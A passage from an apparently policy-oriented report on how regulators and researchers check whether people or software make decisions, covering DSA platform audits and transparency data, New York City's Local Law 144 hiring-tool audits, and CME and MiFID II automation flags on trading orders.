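The methods used to audit other platforms have drawn similar criticism. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in *Beyond the Checkbox*, a study presented at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. They compared how auditors had tested compliance with the rules on recommendation systems, advertising that uses sensitive data and advertising to minors, and found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth for AI systems.

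They attribute this to auditing standards designed for accounts and office software. Auditors inspect documents, watch a procedure, question staff, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves. These checks show that a control works at one moment. That is reasonable for an approval process that rarely changes, but a recommendation system can behave differently for each user and from week to week. The study adds that the Commission's rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no threshold, so each auditor decides how much is enough.

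An auditor who relies on the platform's own explanations can also confirm a false one. The study cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A statement that a person reviewed a post could be wrong in the same way if software fills it in.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record how the platform's algorithms respond. To find out whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, an auditor could create accounts for fictional teenagers with different interests and compare the advertisements they see. This method suits the rule on advertising to minors better than the clauses on automation. A simulated user can post something, have it removed and complain, but the reply would look the same whether a person or a program had written it, although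 the time it took to arrive might offer a clue. Solarova and colleagues also warn that strict common standards could prevent auditors from adapting to different platforms, which is one argument for leaving auditors some discretion.

In both rounds of audits, most platforms failed overall but passed most of the individual requirements. These results come from *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact, a magazine published by KPMG, one of the firms that audit platforms.

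| Conclusion | First round, 2023–24 | Second round, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Of the platforms that published second-round reports, 19 received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a "positive with comments" opinion, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. The shopping platform Temu and the adult site XNXX had not published a report by December 2025, according to KPMG (2026).

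Compact interprets the change as a measurable improvement in compliance. Platforms had a year to act on the first recommendations, but the second round also included platforms that had not been in the first, and at least two had new auditors. The three shares add up to 100% in each round, so there is no separate category for clauses on which an auditor gave no conclusion. FTI gave negative conclusions on X's systemic risks, but BDO's later report left those conclusions blank. If KPMG left such blanks out of its count, the negative share would fall even if no platform changed what it does.

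The third round of audits covers 2025–26. Compact expected it to also include the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, new rules on researchers' access to data and guidelines on protecting minors. None of these additions is mainly about whether a person or a machine decides what stays online.

### What the Commission can do itself

The Commission can overcome several of the obstacles that stopped X's auditors. Article 67 lets it demand information by simple request or binding decision. Article 69 lets it enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and require explanations of algorithms and computer systems. It can bring experts and auditors it has appointed, so they don't depend on the platform for their next contract. Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms and require a company to preserve documents. It can fine a company up to 1% of worldwide annual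 turnover for giving misleading information or refusing an inspection, and up to 6% for breaching the Act's main obligations.

The European Commission's first known use of these powers against X was a written request for information. On 8 May 2024 it asked about a cut of about 20% in X's content moderators since the previous October, Euronews (2024) reported. X had stopped listing moderators for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, leaving seven EU languages listed. A representative of X replied that outsiders had misread the change as a breach of the rules, and that it was "more effective to have automated tools than human resources".

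X could be right that the cut was lawful, because the Act lets it automate its initial decisions. But if no moderator reads Polish, the staff member who decides the handbag seller's complaint has to rely on translation software, and may not be "appropriately qualified" as the Act requires. FTI's audit that summer found that X met the rule on human decisions in complaints, but that its transparency report lacked detail on moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise. BDO's published steps for auditing the complaints rule a year later do not mention language.

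In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommendation system, ordered it to preserve records of future changes to that system, and requested access to some of its technical interfaces so that Commission staff could examine moderation directly. The steps the Commission announced before fining X in December 2025 did not include an on-site inspection. Under Article 40, the Commission or the national regulator can also ask a platform for data to check its compliance, or for an explanation of how its algorithms work. According to X's two audits, it had received no such request up to the end of June 2025.

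The €120 million fine was the first under the Act. It concerned X's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, and did not settle whether X discloses its use of automation when people report illegal content. To test the human review of complaints, the Commission could order X to provide its full log of complaint decisions for a month, including the reviewer, language and time spent for each. X would still produce the log itself, but it would risk a fine for leaving anything out, and the Commission could check the total against the complaints that users say they sent.

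## Checking platforms' automation claims from outside

Outsiders can check X's statements of reasons in a way its auditors did not describe. Since 25 September 2023, the largest platforms have had to send each statement, stripped of personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs and anyone can download. Researchers can compare what a company declared there about automation with what it published elsewhere. They can also report content themselves, time the platform's replies and consider whether a person could have replied that quickly.

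### What a platform files

When the platform in the earlier example removes the Polish user's handbag advertisement, it files a record of the restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the type of content, the dates of posting and removal, and whether somebody had reported the advertisement. The record also has two fields on automation: "automated detection", which takes yes or no, and "automated decision", which takes not automated, partially automated or fully automated. If software found the advertisement and a clerk decided to remove it, the platform should enter "yes" and "not automated".

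Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, counted 33 fields about each decision, of which only eight were always mandatory. One mandatory field is for the facts behind the decision and holds up to 5,000 characters. In a sample of 131 million statements from 19 to 28 November 2023, TikTok filled this field with the same short sentence 98.5% of the time, saying only that it had acted on its own investigations.

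The database does not include the removed content. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the format against ten questions, including whether a reader could work out the decision again from the record, and found that a reader could not. The paper does not count this as a defect, since the database has to leave out personal data. But an outsider looking at a single statement cannot tell whether its automation entry is true.

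### Two accounts from one company

Platforms also publish the periodic transparency reports that X's auditors examined, which give totals for much of the same moderation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared eight social networks' reports with all 353 million statements the networks filed in the database's first 100 days.

X contradicted itself the most. In its report for 28 August to 20 October 2023, it attributed 36.5% of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its 2 million actions on accounts to automated means. In the database, it marked all 466,400 of its statements as involving no automation.

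Facebook reported that it had automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content between late April and the end of September 2023, 94% of the total. Instagram, also owned by Meta, reported 75.1 million, or 98%. In the database, however, neither platform marked any decision as fully automated, and both marked almost all of them as partially automated. TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction. It reported that software had made 45% of its removals of non-advertising content in September 2023, but the figure in the database, which is easier to search than TikTok's report, was 95%.

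*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. In the last 100 days of that period, X still marked 99% of its statements as entirely manual. A longer version of the study, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that regulators use the database to demand explanations when a platform's figures conflict with other evidence.

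From July 2025 the Commission required all platforms to use the same templates for their reports, which should have made the two accounts easier to reconcile. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of these reports, for July to December 2025, with 630 million statements. X again marked nearly everything as manual, and Meta again reported extensive automation but filed no fully automated decision. The number of decisions also often differed between the reports and the statements. The table compares the actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules.

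| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

These gaps matter more to an inspector than the automation labels. An inspector who used the database to sample YouTube's decisions about users' content would be drawing from fewer than one in 100 of the actions that YouTube itself reported. Even if the labels on those actions were all correct, the inspector could still learn almost nothing about the rest.

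Agreement between the two accounts would not prove much either, because the same company writes both. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, describe the comparison as a test of coherence, not accuracy. They propose a second check in which regulators or approved researchers obtain the platform's own data under Article 40 of the DSA, work out which statements it should have filed and compare them with those it did file. This would reveal removals the platform had not reported. It would show whether a person or a machine made each decision only if the platform's internal data recorded that reliably.

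### Why the accounts might differ

None of this shows that a company lied. The database's documentation defines "fully automated" to mean that the whole decision process ran without human intervention, but Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci could not find a definition of "decision process". Meta says its reviewers check its software's accuracy. If those checks count as part of the process, every removal involves a person, and Meta can call all its removals partially automated.

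The three authors disagree with Meta's labels and propose counting a decision as fully automated if nobody looked at the particular post or account, regardless of who trained or checked the software. This is close to the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. Without such a rule, Meta can give the same label to a post that no employee saw and one that a moderator removed on the software's recommendation. A regulator measuring how much Meta delegates needs to separate those two cases.

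Differences in definitions cannot explain every gap. YouTube's two counts of advertisements agree to within 2%, but its report gives a far higher share of automated decisions than its statements do, a difference about as large as that between 10% and 77%. Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions as automated in this comparison, so a disagreement over "partially" and "fully" cannot have caused it. They suggest that platforms may run the two kinds of reporting separately. At X, they think different teams seem to be responsible, because its reports are much better than its database records, but they say the data cannot establish the cause.

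The exemption for spam may partly excuse X's 2023 figures. About 95% of X's actions on accounts concerned spam and manipulation, so the exemption may cover most of the 1.5 million automated account actions. It probably does not cover most of the roughly 20,000 automated actions on content, since violent speech and abuse were the largest categories. X also files statements only about illegal content that somebody has reported. Its staff may have decided those cases by hand, in which case X's labels are correct but its filing is badly incomplete.

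The volume of X's decisions doesn't rule out that people made them. X filed about 4,700 statements a day in the first 100 days, and at five minutes each that is a day's work for about 49 people. Researchers doubted the manual label because X recorded every decision as falling on the day the user posted the content. Nearly all the items were also "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images, which are hard for people to identify in bulk. But software would not produce a perfect same-day record either. TikTok, which labelled 92% of its decisions fully automated, acted on the same day only 89% of the time. A likelier explanation may be that X's reporting system enters the same date in both fields, in which case the recorded dates don't show whether people or machines made the decisions.

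### Timing the replies

*Rights without reach* describes how HateAid, a German organisation that counsels people targeted by online abuse, tested platforms by reporting 301 pieces of content to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Its lawyers had first judged each item very likely to be illegal. HateAid made the reports between April 2024 and July 2025 and followed the results until mid-August. It filed 134 complaints through the platforms' own procedures against refusals to remove content.

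X decided 70% of HateAid's reports within an hour, 30% in less than ten minutes and 9% in less than five. It decided 88% of HateAid's complaints within an hour. Facebook decided 14% of reports within an hour and Instagram 5%. TikTok's response times were unusually regular. In 2024 it answered 62% of the reports it processed, and 76% of complaints, after exactly 30 minutes. Many other answers came at multiples of half an hour, such as one day, seven hours and 30 minutes. The pattern still appeared in 36% of reports in 2025. When YouTube answered, it usually did so within a day, but in 2024 it sent no decision on 48% of reports.

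HateAid concluded that the regular intervals of TikTok's replies strongly indicate automation and that the speed of X's replies suggests it. It took the slower replies from Facebook and Instagram as a sign that people were assessing the reports, as Meta states. None of TikTok's replies mentioned automation, which Article 16(6) would have required it to disclose, and X gave no information about automation either. X states in its transparency report that people oversee every report and complaint. TikTok states in its transparency report that software first checks reported content against the company's rules, and that a moderator considers the law only if the software finds no breach.

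HateAid acknowledges that its sample was not representative. It found the content by searching and through cases that people brought to its counselling service. If the 301 reports were spread evenly across the platforms, X received about 60 and decided five or six of them (9%) in less than five minutes. Nobody outside the platforms knows whether a person or a machine decided each case, so HateAid could not check how often a fast reply had come from a machine, or a slow one from a person.

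A reply time includes both the time the report waited and the time spent deciding. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim was evidence about its doctors because it measured only their work. HateAid could see only the total, which is the most time a person could have spent deciding. In each year of the test, X decided one report within a minute, so nobody spent longer than that on either report. But a moderator can read a one-line insult and click "remove" in 20 seconds, so a reply within a minute doesn't show that the decision was automated. Researchers can more easily infer automated share trading from speed, because computers can react to prices faster than any person.

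Human moderators can reply quickly for ordinary reasons. A platform that ignores a notice of illegal content can become liable for that content, so it has reason to put more staff on those reports than on others. A moderator may also close 50 similar reports with one click. In June 2025, HateAid became a "trusted flagger", whose notices platforms must prioritize, but that could explain fast replies only in the last weeks of the test. So BDO's finding that staff decided X's complaints could be true even though most of HateAid's took under an hour.

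Slow decisions are no better as evidence of human work. Shahi and colleagues found that Facebook repeatedly made some moderation decisions about a month after the user posted. This might reflect people reviewing content in batches or software running on a schedule.

A program almost certainly produces TikTok's half-hour response times, but that program may not make the decisions. Response times of exactly 30 minutes mean that the timing starts with each report. If TikTok sent all its replies on the hour and half-hour, someone who reported a post at 10:12 would hear back at 10:30, after 18 minutes. The system might check every 30 minutes after a report whether a decision exists, and send it if so. A decision would then appear to have taken 30 minutes whether software made it instantly or a moderator made it after 12 minutes. One that a moderator made after 31 hours and ten minutes would appear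 to have taken one day, seven hours and 30 minutes.

### Which times would tell people from machines

Someone timing a platform's replies could see the same figures whether software made 0%, 30% or 100% of the decisions. For example, a platform might answer 100 reports in a day, 30 within ten minutes, another 40 within the hour and 30 later. Staff might have decided all of them, taking urgent cases first. Software might have decided the fastest 30 and staff the other 70. Or software might have decided all 100 in a second each, with the platform delaying most of the replies.

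Now suppose reports rise tenfold one evening and the platform adds no staff. The table gives invented times for 100 of that evening's reports.

| Time to reply | Ordinary day, any arrangement | Busy evening, staff decide everything | Busy evening, software decides the fastest 30 | Busy evening, software decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 30 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 to 60 minutes | 40 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
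| Over an hour | 30 | 90 | 65 | 30 |

The three arrangements now look different, because human reviewers' queues get longer under load and software's mostly do not. A tester could send a few reports during a major news event and compare the response times with those from a quiet week, without having to flood the platform. The test can still fail if the platform has reserve staff or deliberately lengthens its delays when busy. It also requires many more reports than HateAid sent to each platform.

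Comparing the speed of a decision with the time needed to review the material would give stronger evidence. If a platform rules a 20-minute video lawful three minutes after the first report, nobody watched the whole video at normal speed in response to that report. A person might still have made the ruling from the title or a few frames.

A tester can also vary something that affects software but not people. HateAid did this almost by accident when it reported "algospeak", insults written with emojis or unusual characters to get past filters. In 2024 TikTok made no decision for at least three months on 71% of the clearly illegal algospeak that HateAid reported. That would be surprising if a person who knew the codes read every report, but not if software sorted the reports first. It does not show that software made the final decisions, because reports that the software could not resolve may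 have sat in a queue for moderators who never reached them. A better test would send pairs of reports about the same insult, one in plain words and one in code, and compare the replies.

The public database offers a further test for platforms that moderate in office hours. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn's decisions dropped sharply at weekends. Its moderators may be off work then, but its users also post less. A researcher could separate the two explanations, without asking LinkedIn for anything, by looking only at content posted on a Saturday. If LinkedIn removes it that day, software or a weekend shift is probably responsible, but if the removals bunch on Monday, people probably make them. The test works only if LinkedIn's dates are right, and according to Shahi and colleagues, LinkedIn is one of four platforms that have filed statements in which the moderation decision came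 before the post.

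## New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Yet employers that use software to judge applicants often publish nothing. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, which depends on how much its recruiters rely on the software.

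### What employers must do

The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an "automated employment decision tool" as a computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation, which the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The process must be based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.

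The law covers screening as well as the final decision, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. But it does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. An employer can therefore use software to choose whom to approach without an audit or a notice.

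The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose it advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The women's rate divided by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Under Local Law 144, the employer must publish this ratio but may keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but needs no approval from the city.

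If the software gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth. This calculation does not show how much the recruiters relied on the software.

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. They can give notice in the job posting, by post or email, or on the careers page. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to ask for an accommodation under other laws. Employers need not offer a human-only review unless another law requires one.

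Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it means one tool, an employer that uses an unaudited tool for a year owes at most $547,500. If it means one applicant, an employer with 200 applicants could owe $300,000 for a single day.

### A recruiter and a score

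The department's rule, which AGORA reproduces, narrows the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

Suppose a hospital is hiring for a billing job. Software scores each résumé, and a recruiter separately rates each applicant's experience and writing sample, all out of 100. If the software's score counts for 40% of the total and the two ratings for 30% each, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the score counts for 30% and the ratings for 35% each, the law doesn't apply, even though the software and its scores are the same. Equal weights would also keep the hospital outside the law.

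The lower weight may change little in practice. Recruiters tend to give similar ratings to similar people. Suppose their ratings all fall between 70 and 80, while the software's scores range from 20 to 95. At a weight of 30%, the software's score can move an applicant's total by up to 22.5 points, while each of the two human ratings can move it by only 3.5. The software then largely determines who ranks highest, but the hospital can still argue that the software's score is the least important of the three criteria.

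Many recruiters don't write down weights. If the hospital's recruiter opens only the 50 highest-scoring of 200 applications, the software alone has rejected the other 150, which the law seems to cover. But if the recruiter receives all 200 sorted by score and stops reading after 50, the same 150 applications go unread, and the hospital can say that a person was free to consider everyone.

In practice, the law catches automated decisions and only some augmented ones. A law firm concluded in the National Law Review that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in a decision or the most significant one. Wright and colleagues knew of no vendor in 2024 whose product fully replaced human discretion in hiring, so coverage almost always depended on how much weight a recruiter gave the software. Two employers could lease the same product and have different legal duties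 because they described their internal process differently.

Other states have since adopted broader wording, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI for covered employment purposes, however much weight the AI carries. By June, though, the state had postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in the decision. The hospital would find it harder to argue that a score with a 30% weight falls outside that definition.

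### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

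| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent to people after they applied. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, and other kinds of employer may behave differently. The sampling pool also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which if anything raised the count.

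These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The researchers call the situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. They list seven possible explanations, which the table compares with the law's requirements.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
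| It uses a tool but decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor, or waiting for one | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Yes, if it is still using the tool |
| It emails or posts its notices to applicants | No, but its audit summary must still be online |
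| It published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The students could not tell from the web pages they found what share of the employers covered by the law had met its main requirement. If only the 18 employers with published audits used tools that the law covers, all of them had met it. If 300 of the 391 employers used such tools, 6% had.

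The employers' replies did little to settle the question. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Some employers stated on their careers pages that they did not rely "solely" on software. That isn't enough to escape the law, because a score can carry the most weight without being the only factor.

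Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Good software could explain some of the high ratios, but selective publication fits the interviews better.

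In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. It found more audits but did not resolve who should have published them. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, but such software may only store and sort applications, so the gap between the two figures does not measure evasion.

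### The Comptroller checks the department

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and re-examined its reviews of employers.

The department relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work at DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on these audits.

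A better helpline would have solved only part of the problem, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used one. Complaints are therefore more likely to expose an employer that sent a notice but skipped the audit than one that did neither.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. One company could account for several violations, so the count doesn't give a failure rate, and the department might have found an innocent explanation for some. Even so, the difference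 is large, given that both reviews used the same documents. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an agreement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but the state auditors found that it had used neither in reaching its decisions.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled these lists. Both reviews therefore tested whether these employers' disclosures were correct, not whether other employers had failed to declare tools. The state auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers and vendors that the law might cover. The department did not routinely follow such leads.

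In its response, the department argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. The first point is weak, since the complaint line lost most of the test calls and the department's review covered only employers that had published something. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. It would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a way to find violations without them, or fully investigate the 17 violations the auditors had identified.

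### A list, a right of entry and technical staff

Bank examiners can ask for a bank's model inventory, but the department has no equivalent, because employers do not have to register their tools or send it their audits. It also keeps no public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers posting each new audit at the same web address as the last, so the old one is lost unless somebody saves it. Vendors know which employers lease their software, and with their client lists the department could ask employers that had published no audit why they hadn't. But Local Law 144 puts no duties on vendors, and many are based outside the city.

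Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no proactive powers to investigate or demand documents, while the state auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. Both could be largely right. The department can read careers pages and open a case without a complaint, and its commissioner has subpoena authority, according to WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). But Local Law 144 does not give department staff a routine right, like a bank examiner's, to visit firms, question recruiters and pull files. A subpoena must also name a recipient, which is difficult without a list.

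The demonstrations the department has agreed to use would show where a score appears on a recruiter's screen, but not how much weight the recruiter gave it last March. To judge that, an inspector would need past applicants' scores and the record of who got an interview. If the hospital's recruiter had interviewed 48 of the 50 top-scoring applicants and only two of the other 150, the inspector could reasonably doubt that the score was the least important criterion. Like a loan officer's low rate of disagreement with the software, this pattern would not be proof, so the inspector would then need to read the files.

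The department also lacked people who could judge such evidence. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the department still did not consistently consult the technology office when deciding whether a tool fell under the law.

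Staffing improved in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. On 16 September Levine announced a research and analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The mayor also plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of about 450. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming technology they used. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

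Levine's largest case so far, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in September, was about pay, but one of its terms could also work for hiring. DoorDash has to set up a system for workers to send details of their trips directly to the department, so the department's analysts no longer depend on the company's figures alone. Job applicants could similarly report when they applied and when they received a rejection. A rejection two minutes after a 3 a.m. application would give the department a reason to ask the employer about its software, even if the employer had never published an audit.

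In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. According to Hoodline (2026), a bill filed in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. Applicants could use the portal only if they had reason to suspect that software had screened them.

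## Automation labels on trading orders

An order to buy or sell on an exchange has no effect until it leaves the firm, whereas a hiring decision can stay inside an employer's computers. The exchange records when each order arrives and can require the sender to state whether a person or a program produced it. US futures exchanges and EU financial markets require this label. Their regulators can therefore compare each order's label with the exchange's record of how the sender behaved.

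### The manual-order indicator

CME Group runs the largest US futures exchanges, where traders buy and sell contracts tied to the future price of things such as oil, cattle or government bonds. Firms send orders to its electronic platform, Globex, as messages made up of fields numbered according to FIX, a format that much of the financial industry shares. Field 1028, the manual-order indicator, labels an order as manual (Y) or automated (N), according to CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*.

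The sender labels an order as manual or automated before any trade takes place. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an automated order as one that a system generates or routes without human intervention. A manual order is one that a person enters directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and that goes to the exchange immediately and in full. The message format has required the label since June 2011. The exchange later added the requirement to Rule 536.B, so a wrong label now breaks that rule.

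Clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades, must tell customers about the field and verify with them that it is filled in correctly. A clearing firm must also act if it knows, or should know, that a customer is filling it in incorrectly. It must keep a record of every message to and from Globex for at least five years, or make sure that someone else does. The records must include timestamps that are precise to the millisecond or better and that the person entering the order cannot alter.

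Honest users can still get the label wrong. Since June 2021, traders who send orders from an Excel spreadsheet have had to enter the label themselves in the order formula, according to CME Group's *Upcoming CME Direct Excel Order Entry Update* (2021). Someone who copies a formula written for manual use into a program that trades by itself could mislabel every order the program sends.

### The European flag

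The EU's main law on financial markets is MiFID II. Its Article 48, *Systems resilience, circuit breakers and electronic trading*, requires exchanges to be able to identify algorithmic orders, the algorithm behind each one and the person who initiated the order. Members of the exchange supply this information by flagging their orders, and national regulators can ask for it along with the order book. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* requires trading venues to keep the details of every order available to the regulator.

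After a trade, the firm also sends its regulator a transaction report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires the report to identify the person or algorithm responsible for how the firm carried out the order. If both played a part, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. The user guide *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements* shows that trading software has separate fields for the investment decision and the execution decision, and that either field can hold a code for a person or an algorithm.

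The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, considers trading algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of the order, such as its price, quantity or timing, beyond simply routing it. This applies even if a trader authorises each order, because a computer still set the terms. ESMA gives this interpretation in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding.

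The two systems treat some orders differently. Suppose a trader ends up buying 500 futures contracts.

| How the order came about | CME label | EU treatment |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the terms and types in one order | Manual | Not algorithmic |
| She types 500 into a program that sends 50 orders of ten over an hour | Automated | Algorithmic, though she made the investment decision |
| A program alerts her to an opportunity, and she sets the terms and types in the order | Manual | Not algorithmic |
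| A program sets the price and quantity, and she approves | Automated if the program generates the order, apparently manual if she retypes it | Algorithmic |

CME's label mainly describes how the order reached the exchange. In the second row, the trader chose what to buy and how much, yet the exchange receives 50 orders labeled automated. In the last row, she might do nothing but type the order, and it would still be labeled manual. Under the EU definition, a firm can't avoid the algorithmic label by having a trader nominally approve the program's proposals, but the label also applies when the trader studied a proposal for an hour before approving it.

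The EU definition of algorithmic trading is a poor basis for a numerical cap. ESMA now considers professional trading without algorithms an exception, so nearly every trading firm would exceed a 50% cap. The same flag also applies to a simple formula for splitting orders and to a machine-learning model that picks the trades. ESMA notes that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that conventional algorithms then turn into orders. A regulator who wanted to limit only AI would need a more specific label.

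### What the US labels have shown

Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, have published several studies that use CME's classification of trades as automated or manual. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) compares two consecutive two-year periods. The table shows the automated share of trading volume.

| Product group | Nov 2014 – Oct 2016 | Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 |
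|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |

These figures are now at least eight years old. The rest of the volume included both manual orders and trades made in trading pits or in private deals outside the electronic platform. Almost all trading in coal and electricity futures took place in pits or private deals, so the manual-order indicator provided no information about it. The CFTC (2019) announced that a separate study by its market oversight staff, covering 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018, also found a growing share of automated orders.

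Haynes and Roberts also found that automated orders were matched sooner than manual ones, and that large automated traders often closed a position within a minute of opening it, while manual traders usually held theirs for much longer. These differences are what one would expect if most of the labels were right, but the comparison would not expose a firm that mislabelled a small part of its trading.

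### One market, 24% or 43%

Without reliable labels, researchers have to infer automation from other evidence, and their choice of evidence can greatly change the answer. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for ESMA, used 10.5 million trades and 456 million order messages in 100 shares from nine EU countries. The data came from May 2013, before the MiFID II flags took effect in 2018. The study covered only high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, so its figures do not measure all automation.

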